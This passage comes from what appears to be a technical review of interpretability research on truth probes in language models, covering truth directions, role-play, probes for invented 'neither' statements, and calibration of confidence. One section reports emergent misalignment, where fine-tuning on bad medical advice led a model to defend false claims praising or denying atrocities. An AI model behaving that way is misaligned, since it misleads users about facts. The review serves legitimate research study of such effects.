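| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
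| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues infer that more capable models have a more consistent truth direction. This is plausible, but they count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and they read only one layer of each model. For Llama-3.1-8B they chose layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two components about equal in the instruction-tuned version. A later layer of the same model might have given a better result.

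Bao and colleagues also tested other logical forms in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on single statements did better than chance on pairs joined by "and" or "or", though on three topics they did clearly worse with "or". In a control that gave the model random weights, AUROC on animal classes fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes alone did not produce the distinction.

The probes were also somewhat useful for filtering out wrong answers. The model's sampled answers to trivia questions were right 55% of the time. A probe accepted 80% of these answers, and 64% of the accepted ones were right. This implies that about 20% of the rejected answers were right.

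### Difficulty and instructions

Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to check a statement. The easier factual statements mentioned one city, one city with "not", or two cities joined by "and". The harder ones required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A third group contained equations with one, two or three operations. Truth became readable in early to middle layers for the easier factual statements, but in much later layers for counting and arithmetic.

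Probes also had more trouble telling true statements from false ones when the statements required counting. Probes trained and tested on lists of two cities had an AUROC of about 1.0, but a model can solve these by checking both cities, without counting. With three cities, AUROC dropped to about 0.8, and longer lists made little further difference. A probe trained on two-city lists scored only 0.57 on five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for one trained on five-city lists. In arithmetic, a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. The pattern held in all four models tested, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters.

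Poulis and colleagues attribute this to having to track intermediate results, since the facts about the cities stay the same. However, they did not check whether the models could answer the counting questions. If a model loses count, the probe's poor score may reflect the model's uncertainty about the statement, even though researchers can easily label it. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that longer lists also make the sentences longer.

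Adding an instruction to the prompt can change the truth direction even for easy facts. One condition used only the statement as the prompt, while another put "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the truth directions from these two conditions were almost perpendicular for the easy factual tasks. Differently worded instructions, however, gave very similar directions.

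The low cosine is weak evidence by itself, but probes from the first condition also lost much of their accuracy in the second at some layers. Removing the word "Answer" brought the direction back close to the original, so the question alone does not explain the shift. A meaningless opening ("Green table running bright.") also moved the direction, but less. Truth probe scores are therefore hard to compare between prompts, even when the statement is the same.

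### One truth direction or several

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) looked for several directions that each change a model's verdicts. They asked Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals. They then searched for perpendicular vectors. Adding one should turn "No" into "Yes" for false statements, and removing it should turn "Yes" into "No" for true ones, with little effect on responses to unrelated instructions. These vectors define a cone, which consists of all their mixtures λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ in which no λ is negative. Yu and colleagues tested 64 random mixtures from each cone.

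This table gives the percentage of answers that switched.

| Model | 1 direction | 3 directions | 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 98.6 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 67.2 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 53.7 | 27.1 |

In the larger models, at least five perpendicular directions can each control the answer. They may not all represent truth, because the model could only choose between "Yes" and "No", and a direction that only makes the word "Yes" more likely would pass both switching tests.

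Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specialised truth directions exist side by side. They collected statements that are true or false by definition, empirically, logically, within a work of fiction, or ethically, and removed ambiguous examples by hand. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one of these types worked well on the others but badly on two datasets about lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the data together did well on every dataset, so the failed transfer did not rule out a shared direction.

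Ying and colleagues looked for specialised directions by removing the directions that worked for all types and training new probes on each type separately. These probes were accurate on their own type but close to chance on the others. In a steering test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most specialised directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. The general direction may therefore be useful for monitoring a model without being part of how the model produces its answers.

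They also compared directions with a version of cosine similarity that takes account of how the test activations vary:

similarity = wₐᵀΣw_b / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ · w_bᵀΣw_b)

Here wₐ and w_b are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for cosine similarity. The difference is large because the activations varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192.

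A single direction may also separate true from false statements less well when a model knows less. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared one truth axis with a full linear probe in small language models. The gap between them grew with the share of facts the model could not produce. So even statements clearly labeled true or false may not differ in a simple way inside the model.

### Wording and likelihood

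Wording is the simplest property other than truth that a truth probe might detect. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this possibility on Marks and Tegmark's data with a classifier given only words and short phrases. The classifier performed close to chance on most of the datasets.

Transfer between datasets gave mixed results. When trained on city statements and their negations and tested on negated Spanish translations, the wording classifier was 50% accurate, while Marks and Tegmark's probes reached 96% on LLaMA-2-13B and 99% on 70B, so wording cannot explain the probes' success. But when trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the classifier was 0% accurate, because the same pairs of numbers now had the opposite labels. The 70B probe was 55% accurate and the 13B probe only 7%, much as if the 13B probe had learned which numbers usually come first in a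 true sentence.

A second possibility is that truth directions separate likely text from unlikely text, since language models learn mainly by predicting words. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth of city statements correlated at 0.85 with the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned them. For negated city statements, the correlation was −0.63. For example, "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", although it makes the sentence false.

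A probe that tracked likelihood would therefore label true negated statements false and false ones true. Poulis and colleagues saw this in layers 4 to 10, but not in the middle layers. So likelihood, or a simple association between Paris and France, is a good explanation of the early directions but a poor one of the later directions.

The same correlations make some positive results hard to interpret. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) tests probes from layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B on truth datasets. The probes were trained to separate likely from unlikely non-factual text. The paper reports that they transfer better with centroids, which are vectors computed from part of the layer, than with ordinary activations. It concludes that centroids capture the act of producing a truthful statement. But a probe that had learned only likelihood would also do well on affirmative statements, because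 the likely ones are mostly true.

Truth probes may also be sensitive to how familiar a statement's form is. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trains probes on ordinary statements and tests them on altered versions that look less like normal text. Poulis and colleagues cite it as evidence that such probes are more fragile than earlier work suggested.

### Agreement with the context

Truth probes also respond to what comes before a statement. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this on Llama-2 and OLMo models with school science questions. One question is whether New York's shortest period of daylight falls in December or June. The hypothesis is that one of these answers is correct, and the premises before it are relevant facts, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere.

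For Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression probe trained without premises gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. Premises made of random characters moved the scores about as much as the real ones (1.04 times), and unrelated premises nearly as much (0.90 times), so these shifts alone don't show sensible reasoning from the context. Training the probe with premises present reduced the ratios to 0.52 for random characters and 0.58 for unrelated premises.

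Much of the response to context therefore doesn't reflect agreement with it. Still, there is some evidence that the model uses the relevant part. When Schouten and colleagues moved the premises' activations along the truth direction in Llama-2-13B, the hypotheses' scores changed as expected, by up to about ten percentage points.

Other experiments suggest that a high score can mean "correct according to this text" rather than "true of the real world". Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on bare facts could help tell whether an answer or summary fitted a passage in the prompt. Ying and colleagues found that probes for empirical truth worked well on statements such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is correct only within the story.

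The direction also doesn't simply follow what the user expects. Ying and colleagues asked a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and labelled true statements as lies because they broke that instruction. The result was about 0.55, whereas a probe for literal truth should score far below 0.5 on these labels and a probe for compliance should score near 1.

### What a role would endorse

If a model plays Charles Darwin, it may assert that the luminiferous aether carries light. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether the truth direction then also marks such claims as true. The roles were ten historical figures and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each role, they generated 120 statements that the person would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Both groups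 are false today, so a difference in their probe scores cannot come from a difference in truth. The truth probe was a logistic regression trained on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's data.

Before any role-play, the probe gave an average score of 0.41 to statements that were true both then and now, −1.10 to falsehoods the person would have believed, and −0.97 to falsehoods the person would have rejected. Past belief therefore did not raise a statement's score. But a second probe, trained to separate the two kinds of falsehood, was 95.2% accurate. The cosine between its direction and the truth direction was −0.003, while the cosine between two random directions would typically differ from zero by about 0.023.

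The model thus carries information about what people of an era would have agreed with, and the truth probe barely reflects it. The three average scores are better evidence for this than the cosine. The second probe may also rely on style or topic, because a language model wrote the statements to two different specifications.

Convincing role-play raised the truth scores of the believed falsehoods somewhat, but it changed what the models said much more. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, these scores rose relative to those of the rejected falsehoods by 0.86 after a prompt describing the character, and by 0.93 after fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. But on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning raised the believed falsehoods by only 0.05, to 0.43. When challenged, the fine-tuned models defended such claims 14% of the time.

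Two details weaken the link between the rise and the role itself. First, when Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama biographical facts about a character, the relative rise was 0.88, but it was also 0.67 with facts about other characters and 0.33 to 0.36 with unrelated encyclopaedia facts. These controls produced no rise on the smaller Qwen3-8B. Second, the Llama figures match those for layer 30. The probe was trained on plain text, and at layers 24 to 30 it did no better than chance at separating ordinary true and false statements in chat format. Its AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56, which the main results come from.

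Stronger training moved the scores further. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on many subjects. In Llama, the scores of false statements that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the scale from false to true, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time. Training can therefore move truth scores away from the facts.

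### What a truth probe can say about other statements

Together, these tests suggest that truth directions track truth rather than the alternatives when the statements are short and factual, the directions come from the middle or later layers of a capable model, and the prompt resembles the one used in training. Under those conditions, a high score is good evidence that the model represents a clear statement as true.

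For a statement outside the two classes, the score shows only whether the activation lies nearer to those of clear true statements or clear false ones along one direction. A high score for "Georgia has more inhabitants than Norway" could result from the model interpreting "Georgia" as the US state, from an earlier mention of Atlanta, or from wording that resembles that of true comparisons, and the score alone doesn't show which.

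A low score may also have different causes: the model may represent the statement as false, or the statement's activation may lie on the low-scoring side of the boundary for a reason unrelated to falsehood.

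## Unknown and fictional statements: is there a third signal beside true and false?

Probes with only the classes "true" and "false" have no label for statements about things absent from a model's training data, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained probes with a third class, "neither", and concluded that language models encode a third signal, distinct from truth and falsehood. Their probes distinguished "neither" statements from true and false ones in all 16 models tested. It is less clear what difference the probes detect, because every "neither" statement in the experiments is about things with invented names.

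### Three assumptions behind two-class probes

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that most truth probes depend on three assumptions, all of which they reject:

- One axis: truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single direction, so support for a statement always equals one minus the support for its negation.
- Matching labels: the labels that researchers take from maps and databases are the ones that fit the model's own knowledge.
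- Last token: the final token carries the whole signal. They would rather look for the point at which the sentence makes its claim, such as the country in "The city of Riga is in Latvia".

Their own probe only partly avoids the assumption about labels. The true and false labels for cities come from GeoNames, a geographical database. The 1,400 cities consist of the 700 most populous and a random 700 from the remaining cities with at least 30,000 inhabitants. A model with three billion parameters may have learned nothing about some of these cities, but the probe's training data still labels the statements about them true or false.

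### What counts as "neither"

Suppose both thresholds in their definition are 0.8, so that a statement is "neither" if it and its negation each have a probability below 0.8. If the two probabilities have to add up to 1, "neither" means that the statement's probability is between 0.2 and 0.8, which a well-calibrated two-class probe could detect. A third signal is necessary only if the model tracks support for a statement separately from support for its negation, so that both can be low at once.

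Even then, the definition groups different states together. A small model might give 0.5 to the statement that Dharān is in Nepal and 0.5 to its negation, but only 0.1 each to the Norminsk statement and its negation. All four numbers are below 0.8, so both statements count as "neither", although the Dharān statement is uncertain and the Norminsk statement is unknown. But the experiments tested only unknown statements like the Norminsk one, not contested or underspecified claims.

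### Statements that no model could know

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad made up names rather than looking for real facts that a model has never seen. They measured how often short sequences of letters follow one another in real names and generated new names with the same frequencies. They then searched databases and Google, and dropped names that belonged to something real or differed from a real name by only a letter or two. Of 500 generated city names, 219 remained.

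| Dataset | Statements | Share labelled "neither" | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 7,252 | 24% | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Medical Indications | 6,903 | 14% | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Word Definitions | 8,500 | 41% | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

About half the statements in each dataset contain "not", across all three classes, so negation doesn't indicate the class. But the procedure makes "neither" statements easier to recognise, because each one combines two invented names and none pairs an invented city with a real country.

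For medicines, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also filtered the real and invented names with a program that tags chemicals in biomedical text. They kept real names only if the program recognised them as chemicals, and invented names only if it did not. This is a reasonable way to remove accidental matches, but it means that a much simpler tool than a language model can already distinguish the two groups.

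Invented names also recur. The 876 city statements without "not" use 219 invented cities, an average of four statements per city. The researchers kept each pair of names in one part of the data, but the same city could appear in both the training and test sets with different countries. Real cities such as Riga also recur, but in both true and false statements, so recognising the name reveals the label only for invented cities such as Staakess.

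### Training the three-class probe

The probe is called sAwMIL, short for Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning. It treats a sentence as a "bag" of token activations. The researchers label the whole bag, and training has to work out which tokens justify the label. There are three separate probes, which distinguish true statements from all others, false statements from all others, and "neither" statements from all others. For the "true" probe, training has three stages:

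1. A linear classifier learns from whole sentences. Every token in a false or "neither" sentence should score −1 or lower. A true sentence needs only one positive token, so the target applies to its average. In a sentence of eight tokens, one at +1 and seven at −1 would average (1 − 7)/8 = −0.75, so the average should be at least that.
2. This classifier scores each token in the true sentences. The highest-scoring tokens get a positive label, provided they are in the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in the Riga sentence. All other tokens get a negative label.
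3. A new linear classifier learns from the individual tokens and their new labels, without regard to which sentence they came from.

A final step rescales the three probes' scores and turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_true) + exp(z_false) + exp(z_neither)]

If the rescaled scores *z* are 2 for true, 0 for false and 1 for neither, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.

Because of stage two, only the tokens at the end of "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" can be positive for the "neither" probe, and those of "Staakess" count as negative. The probe therefore can't succeed by responding to every strange name, but it could by responding to one where a known country, disease or noun would normally appear.

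### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of plausible labels with a controlled error rate. It does this by comparing each new statement with labelled statements held back from training, called the calibration set. For three classes, the measure of how badly a label fits is

misfit = [1 − (probability of the label − highest probability of any other label)] / 2

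The misfit runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 1 for the worst. The method computes the misfit of every calibration statement with its correct label, then measures how unusual each candidate label's misfit would be among these values. For example, the statement with probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 could be compared with 19 calibration statements.

| Candidate label | Misfit | Calibration statements that fit as badly or worse | Share, counting the new statement | In the set? |
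|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.285 | 5 | 6/20 = 0.30 | Yes |
| Neither | 0.715 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 | No |
| False | 0.79 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | No |

A label stays in the set if its share is above 0.1, so only "true" remains here. If two calibration statements had fitted as badly as "neither" does here, the share for "neither" would have been 0.15 and the set would have contained two labels. The probe would then have abstained, as it does when the set is empty.

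On average, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time if the new statements come from the same distribution as the calibration set. A probe calibrated on statements about cities therefore loses this guarantee on statements about medicines.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also added conformal prediction to several two-class probes, including the difference-in-means probe of Marks and Tegmark, and counted abstentions as "neither". The calibration set contained only true and false statements. These probes abstain when a score falls in the gap between the two classes, because it fits neither label. A very high score always fits "true" well, however unusual the activation is in other respects. The probes could therefore label invented statements "neither" only if those statements scored near the middle.

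### Results within and across domains

The 16 models came from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had about 3 to 14 billion parameters. The metric was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect sorting and 0 for guessing. Unlike accuracy, it stays at 0 for a classifier that always chooses the most common class. When sAwMIL was trained and tested on the same domain and had to label every statement, it averaged 0.96 on cities, 0.79 on medicines and 0.87 on words.

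The next table shows how well probes did on the two domains they were not trained on.

| Training data | sAwMIL, abstentions left out | sAwMIL, all statements | Ordinary three-class probe | Difference in means with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Medicines | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Words | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.43 |

The ordinary three-class probe reads only the last token and never abstains, so it should be compared with sAwMIL's results on all statements, where the two perform almost equally well. Most of the improvement over the difference in means seems to come from including invented statements in the training data, not from searching over tokens. The search does help when the right token to read is unknown. If the ordinary probe scores every token and classifies by the highest score, its results fall to between 0.24 and 0.40, while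 sAwMIL's stay the same.

Transfer was uneven. Probes trained on words reached 0.90 on cities, but probes trained on cities reached only 0.62 on medicines. The coefficient combines all three classes, so it doesn't show how much of the successful transfer is due to the third class.

### What two-class probes do with invented cities

The difference-in-means probe labelled most statements about invented cities true or false. Which label it chose varied between models:

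| Model | Labelled true | Labelled false | Labelled neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 4% | 79% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7% | 66% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat version | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 55% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat version | 62% | 24% | 14% |

The base and chat versions of Gemma-2-9B give nearly opposite results for invented statements, although the probe classified about nine in ten real statements correctly in both. Invented statements probably differ from real ones mainly in directions other than the truth direction, and their position along the truth direction is incidental. This is more plausible than chat training having led the model to treat an invented claim such as "Staakess is in Marbate" as true.

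The pattern was different when the models were asked directly, with "neither" among the options. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct called 65% of the invented-city statements false and 27% neither, while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct called 28% false and 71% neither. "False" is not clearly a mistake here, since Russell would also have called a statement about a nonexistent city false. The activations can separate invented statements from ordinary false ones even when the model calls both false.

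### Steering and the angle between true and false

To test whether the models use the directions that the probes found, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran them on the start of a true statement, such as "The city of Riga is in". They pushed the last token's activation forwards or backwards along the "true" direction and measured the change in the log probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending with the same number of tokens. The effect of interest is

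effect = (change in correct ending when pushed forwards − change when pushed backwards) − (the same difference for the random ending)

Suppose a forward push raises the log probability of "Latvia" by 0.6 and a backward push lowers it by 0.4, a difference of 1.0. The same pushes raise the log probability of the random ending by 0.3 and lower it by 0.2, a difference of 0.5. The effect is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Subtracting the change in the random ending removes any general disturbance of the output.

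The strongest push had an average effect, divided by the remaining variation in the data, of 0.439 with sAwMIL's direction and 0.155 with the difference in means. The effect was statistically significant in 41 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset with sAwMIL's direction, and in 24 with the difference in means. A probe from Bürger and colleagues, which models truth and polarity separately, had an average effect of 0.411, close to sAwMIL's, but it transferred much less well between domains.

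These figures are absolute values, so a push that made the correct answer less likely would also count. They cover only the "true" direction, so the experiment does not show whether the models use the "neither" direction at all.

The same restriction applies to the geometric evidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report that sAwMIL's "true" and "false" directions have an effective rank of 1.93. Effective rank measures how many independent directions a set of vectors really covers. It is 1 for two exactly opposite vectors and 2 for two perpendicular vectors of equal length. They conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood as simple opposites.

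But the way of training the probes could produce this result by itself. Suppose that true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and "neither" statements (0, −3). Truth and falsehood are then exact opposites on one axis. A difference-in-means probe for true against the rest has the direction

(1, 0) − (−0.5, −1.5) = (1.5, 1.5)

and one for false against the rest has the direction

(−1, 0) − (0.5, −1.5) = (−1.5, 1.5).

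These are perpendicular because both probes must also point away from the "neither" statements. An effective rank near 2 is therefore good evidence that the third class lies off the axis between true and false, but weak evidence that truth and falsehood are asymmetric.

### No truth value, no knowledge or an unfamiliar name

There are at least three things that the "neither" probe could be detecting. The statement may lack a truth value, the model may lack knowledge of the subject, or a name may be unfamiliar. Different statements would tell these explanations apart:

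| Statement | No truth value? | No knowledge? | Unfamiliar name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. | Yes, on Strawson's view | Yes | Yes |
| The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean. | Yes, in the real world | No | No |
| A true statement about a real village that the training data never mentioned | No | Yes | Yes |
| The number of stars in the Milky Way is even. | No | Yes | No |

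Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested only statements like the one about Staakess, for which all three explanations predict the same result. Successful transfer between domains doesn't show which explanation is right either, because they generated the city names, medicine names and nouns in much the same way.

One of their illustrations is evidence against the explanation by truth value. They ran the probes token by token on a sentence that makes no factual claim, and the "neither" probe did not respond, although such a sentence is neither true nor false. This is only one example, but it suggests that the probe responds only to what looks like a factual claim about an unknown thing.

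The paper acknowledges much of this problem. It uses invented statements as stand-ins for gaps in knowledge, and says researchers should check how well these represent unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent facts. It suggests using real events from after a model's training, or texts that reflect human uncertainty. It also notes that its statements are in English, relate only two things to each other and use no negation except "not". The experiments did not cover larger or proprietary models, longer conversations or non-linear probes.

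### Fictional places as a comparison

Dies and colleagues, including Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, added fictional statements to the three datasets so they could compare unfamiliar names with familiar ones. The cities came from books, films and games; the medicines came from lists of fictional drugs; and the words came from Roald Dahl's books and the invented languages Dothraki and Na'vi.

They first measured the probability the models assigned to the names. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the tokens that name the city and its location had an average probability of 0.236 in true statements, 0.229 in false ones and 0.167 in fictional ones, but only 0.022 in invented ones. The invented names had about the same frequencies of letter pairs as the real ones, so spelling alone does not explain this gap. But a probe that only measured how improbable a name is would separate invented cities from real ones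 very well and put fictional cities much closer to the real ones.

They also compared the distances between activations within each group. Fictional statements were about as close to one another as invented ones, or closer. The fictional group is therefore no more scattered than the invented one, but these distances don't measure how far either group lies from true statements.

### What happens when the labels change

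The main experiment tested how much a truth probe changes when researchers redefine "true". Dies and colleagues trained a probe to separate true statements from all others. They then labelled some of the "neither" statements "true", trained a new probe on the same activations, and counted how many judgements flipped.

In the first version of the study, from November 2025, relabelling invented statements produced flip rates of 4.8% and 12.2% in two domains and 40.6% for word definitions. Relabelling fictional statements produced flip rates of at most 8.2%. Dies and colleagues concluded that familiarity makes the representation of truth more stable.

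A revised version from 2026 covers 21 models with up to 72 billion parameters and finds much smaller effects with the sAwMIL probe. The next table gives the percentage of true statements that the original probe classified as true and the new one did not, using combined counts for all models. The random vectors have no meaning, but their averages and spread match those of real activations.

| Relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Words |
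|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statements | 0.8 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Fictional statements | 2.2 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Random vectors | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

With this probe, invented statements cause more flips than fictional ones only for medicines, and they cause fewer for cities. Random vectors cause about as many flips as real sentences. The results from this probe therefore give little support to the claim that familiar content is more stable.

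Only the labels and the probe change, while the language model and its activations stay the same, so even a high flip rate would not show a weakness in the model. If invented statements lay close to true ones, the boundary would have to move when they were relabelled, and some true statements near it would flip. Flips can also occur when the relabelled statements are far away, because they shift the average of the "true" class towards themselves, which tilts the boundary.

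Relabelling random vectors flipped 40% of the difference-in-means probe's correct judgements on true city statements and 79% of those on word definitions. Dies and colleagues attribute these flips to the probe's dependence on class averages, not to the models. The same caution should apply to the earlier figure of 40.6%.

Flips in the other direction are more informative. Of the true city statements that the original sAwMIL probe had missed, the new probe called 63% true when invented statements were relabelled, 40% when fictional statements were relabelled instead, and 14% when random vectors were. The order was the same for medicines and words. One explanation is that the missed statements were about real but obscure things, whose activations resemble those for invented things. That would favour missing knowledge or unfamiliar names over a missing truth value as the source of the signal.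 Part of the effect may come from the number of relabelled items, since a probe with more positive examples tends to call more statements true.

Dies and colleagues also looked for themes among the true statements that flipped to "not true". Rare or obscure concepts were a theme in 15 of the 21 models, and names with several meanings, such as Lima in Ohio, were a theme in 10. These themes are only suggestive, because another language model proposed the descriptions, which the researchers then reviewed and grouped.

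A separate experiment changed the model's input instead of the probe's labels. Each model received a list of statements to treat as true and then answered questions about real facts. The median model withdrew 51% of the true city statements it had previously accepted when the list contained invented cities, and 27% when it contained fictional ones. For word definitions, the figures were 49% and 34%. This is better evidence about the models because their own answers changed. However, a long list of meaningless statements may change how a model interprets the question without changing how it represents the facts.

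### Features for known entities

Research on how chat models decline questions suggests another explanation of the third signal. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) broke the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, which are components that respond to particular concepts, and traced how the features influence one another.

When a user asks a question, features associated with being unable to answer are active by default. If the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this default, and the model names his sport. If it is about "Michael Batkin", an invented name, this suppression doesn't occur, and the model responds that it can't answer. When researchers activated the features for known answers, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

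On this account, the "neither" probe may be detecting that the model has failed to recognise a name. The model would not need to represent the statement as lacking a truth value, or compare the support for it with the support for its negation. A general mechanism for recognising things would also explain why the probe transfers between cities, medicines and words.

The default refusal cannot be the whole explanation, because sAwMIL separates invented cities just as well in base models, which have no chat training. However, models could learn to recognize familiar names before chat training, which could then connect that recognition to declining to answer. The circuit study also used questions to a single chat model, so its findings may not apply to plain statements in smaller models.

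A model can recognise a name but lack the relevant fact. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. They suggest that the familiar name suppressed Claude's default refusal even though the model lacked the answer. If the third signal works the same way, the "neither" probe would miss gaps in knowledge about familiar subjects, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even.

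Steering along the "neither" direction would test this explanation. If the direction is part of the recognition mechanism, adding it should make a chat model decline questions about Paris, and subtracting it should make the model invent facts about Staakess.

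## Uncertainty: confidence and correctness in activations

Uncertain statements, such as the one about Dharān, are harder to label than unknown ones, because researchers can't observe a model's credences directly. They usually train probes to predict something they can check, such as whether the model's answer to a question is right. Many studies call the probe's output uncertainty or confidence, which is accurate only to the extent that the model's wrong answers are also the ones it is uncertain about.

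### Calibration

Probabilities are calibrated if about 70% of the statements with a probability of 0.7 are true, and likewise for every other value. For answers to questions, the comparison is with the share that are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the items into bins by probability, often ten bins, and compare each bin's average probability with its share of correct items:

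ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in bin b − average probability in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of items in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a probe has scored 100 answers, which fall into three bins.

| Answers | Average probability | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |

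The ECE is 0.09, so the probabilities are off by nine percentage points on average. Of the 100 answers, 67 are correct. A probe that gave 0.67 to every answer would have an ECE of 0, but its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones would be 0.5.

A perfect ECE doesn't show why a score is low. Suppose a probe gives a score of 0.5 to each of 200 statements, 100 about unknown facts and 100 ambiguous, and researchers have labelled half of each group true. For an ambiguous statement, this label only means that the reading they chose is true. All 200 statements fall into one bin, where the average probability and the share labelled true are both 0.5, so the ECE is 0 overall and within each group. But the scores are identical, so they can't separate the two groups. Recalibrating wouldn't help, because statements with equal scores would still have equal scores afterwards.

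### Four quantities called confidence

Studies use the word "confidence" for at least four quantities.

| Quantity | How researchers obtain it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | They multiply or average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. | How likely the model was to write this answer in these words |
| Stated confidence | They ask the model for a rating, such as a number from 0 to 100. | What the model writes about its own answer |
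| Predicted correctness | They train a probe on activations from right and wrong answers. | How likely the model's answer is to match the answer key |
| Distance from a truth boundary | They measure how far a statement's activation lies from the boundary of a truth probe. | How clearly the activation falls on the true or the false side |

Token probability mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. If a model is equally likely to write "Bern" and "The city of Bern", each answer has a probability of at most 0.5, even if the model always names the same city. A variant called P(True) partly avoids this problem. Researchers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token for "true".

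Uncertainty also appears at different points on these scales. A truth probe should give an uncertain statement a score near 0.5 and a clear falsehood a score near 0. But if a model guesses someone's year of birth, the guess may have only a 2% chance of being right. A good correctness probe would then give it 0.02, which is close to the score a truth probe should give a clear falsehood.

Two of these quantities can draw on different information even when they concern the same question. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-J's output probabilities with a probe on multiple-choice science questions, reduced to two options each. The outputs were correct on 84.1% of questions, the probe on 88.6%, and a weighted average of the two on 90.5%. Across their datasets, most disagreements occurred where the probe or the output had low confidence. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration on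 those questions, rather than from high-confidence corrections of the model's answers.

### When a score near 0.5 comes from the probe

A score of 0.5 can reflect the limits of the probe rather than the model's uncertainty. A measure from Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, shows one way this can happen. They ran models on questions with supplied answers and averaged the activations for correct and for incorrect answers. Their confidence score for a new answer is

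confidence = exp(−d_c) / [exp(−d_c) + exp(−d_i)]

where d_c is the distance from the activation to the "correct" average and d_i the distance to the "incorrect" one. Distances of 2 and 3 give a confidence of 0.73, but so do distances of 12 and 13, because only the difference between them matters. As in the earlier toy case, an activation that resembles nothing in the training data can therefore score 0.5.

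A probe's design can also change the score without changing the ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares probes that predict whether a model's forecasts will turn out right. Two designs that combine token activations differently ranked forecasts about equally well, but one was persistently overconfident and the other was much better calibrated. Since both probes used activations from the same model, the overconfidence came from the probe.

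Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that a probe can't learn to recognize uncertainty from questions the model nearly always answers correctly. Its scores on harder questions are then uninformative and often too high.

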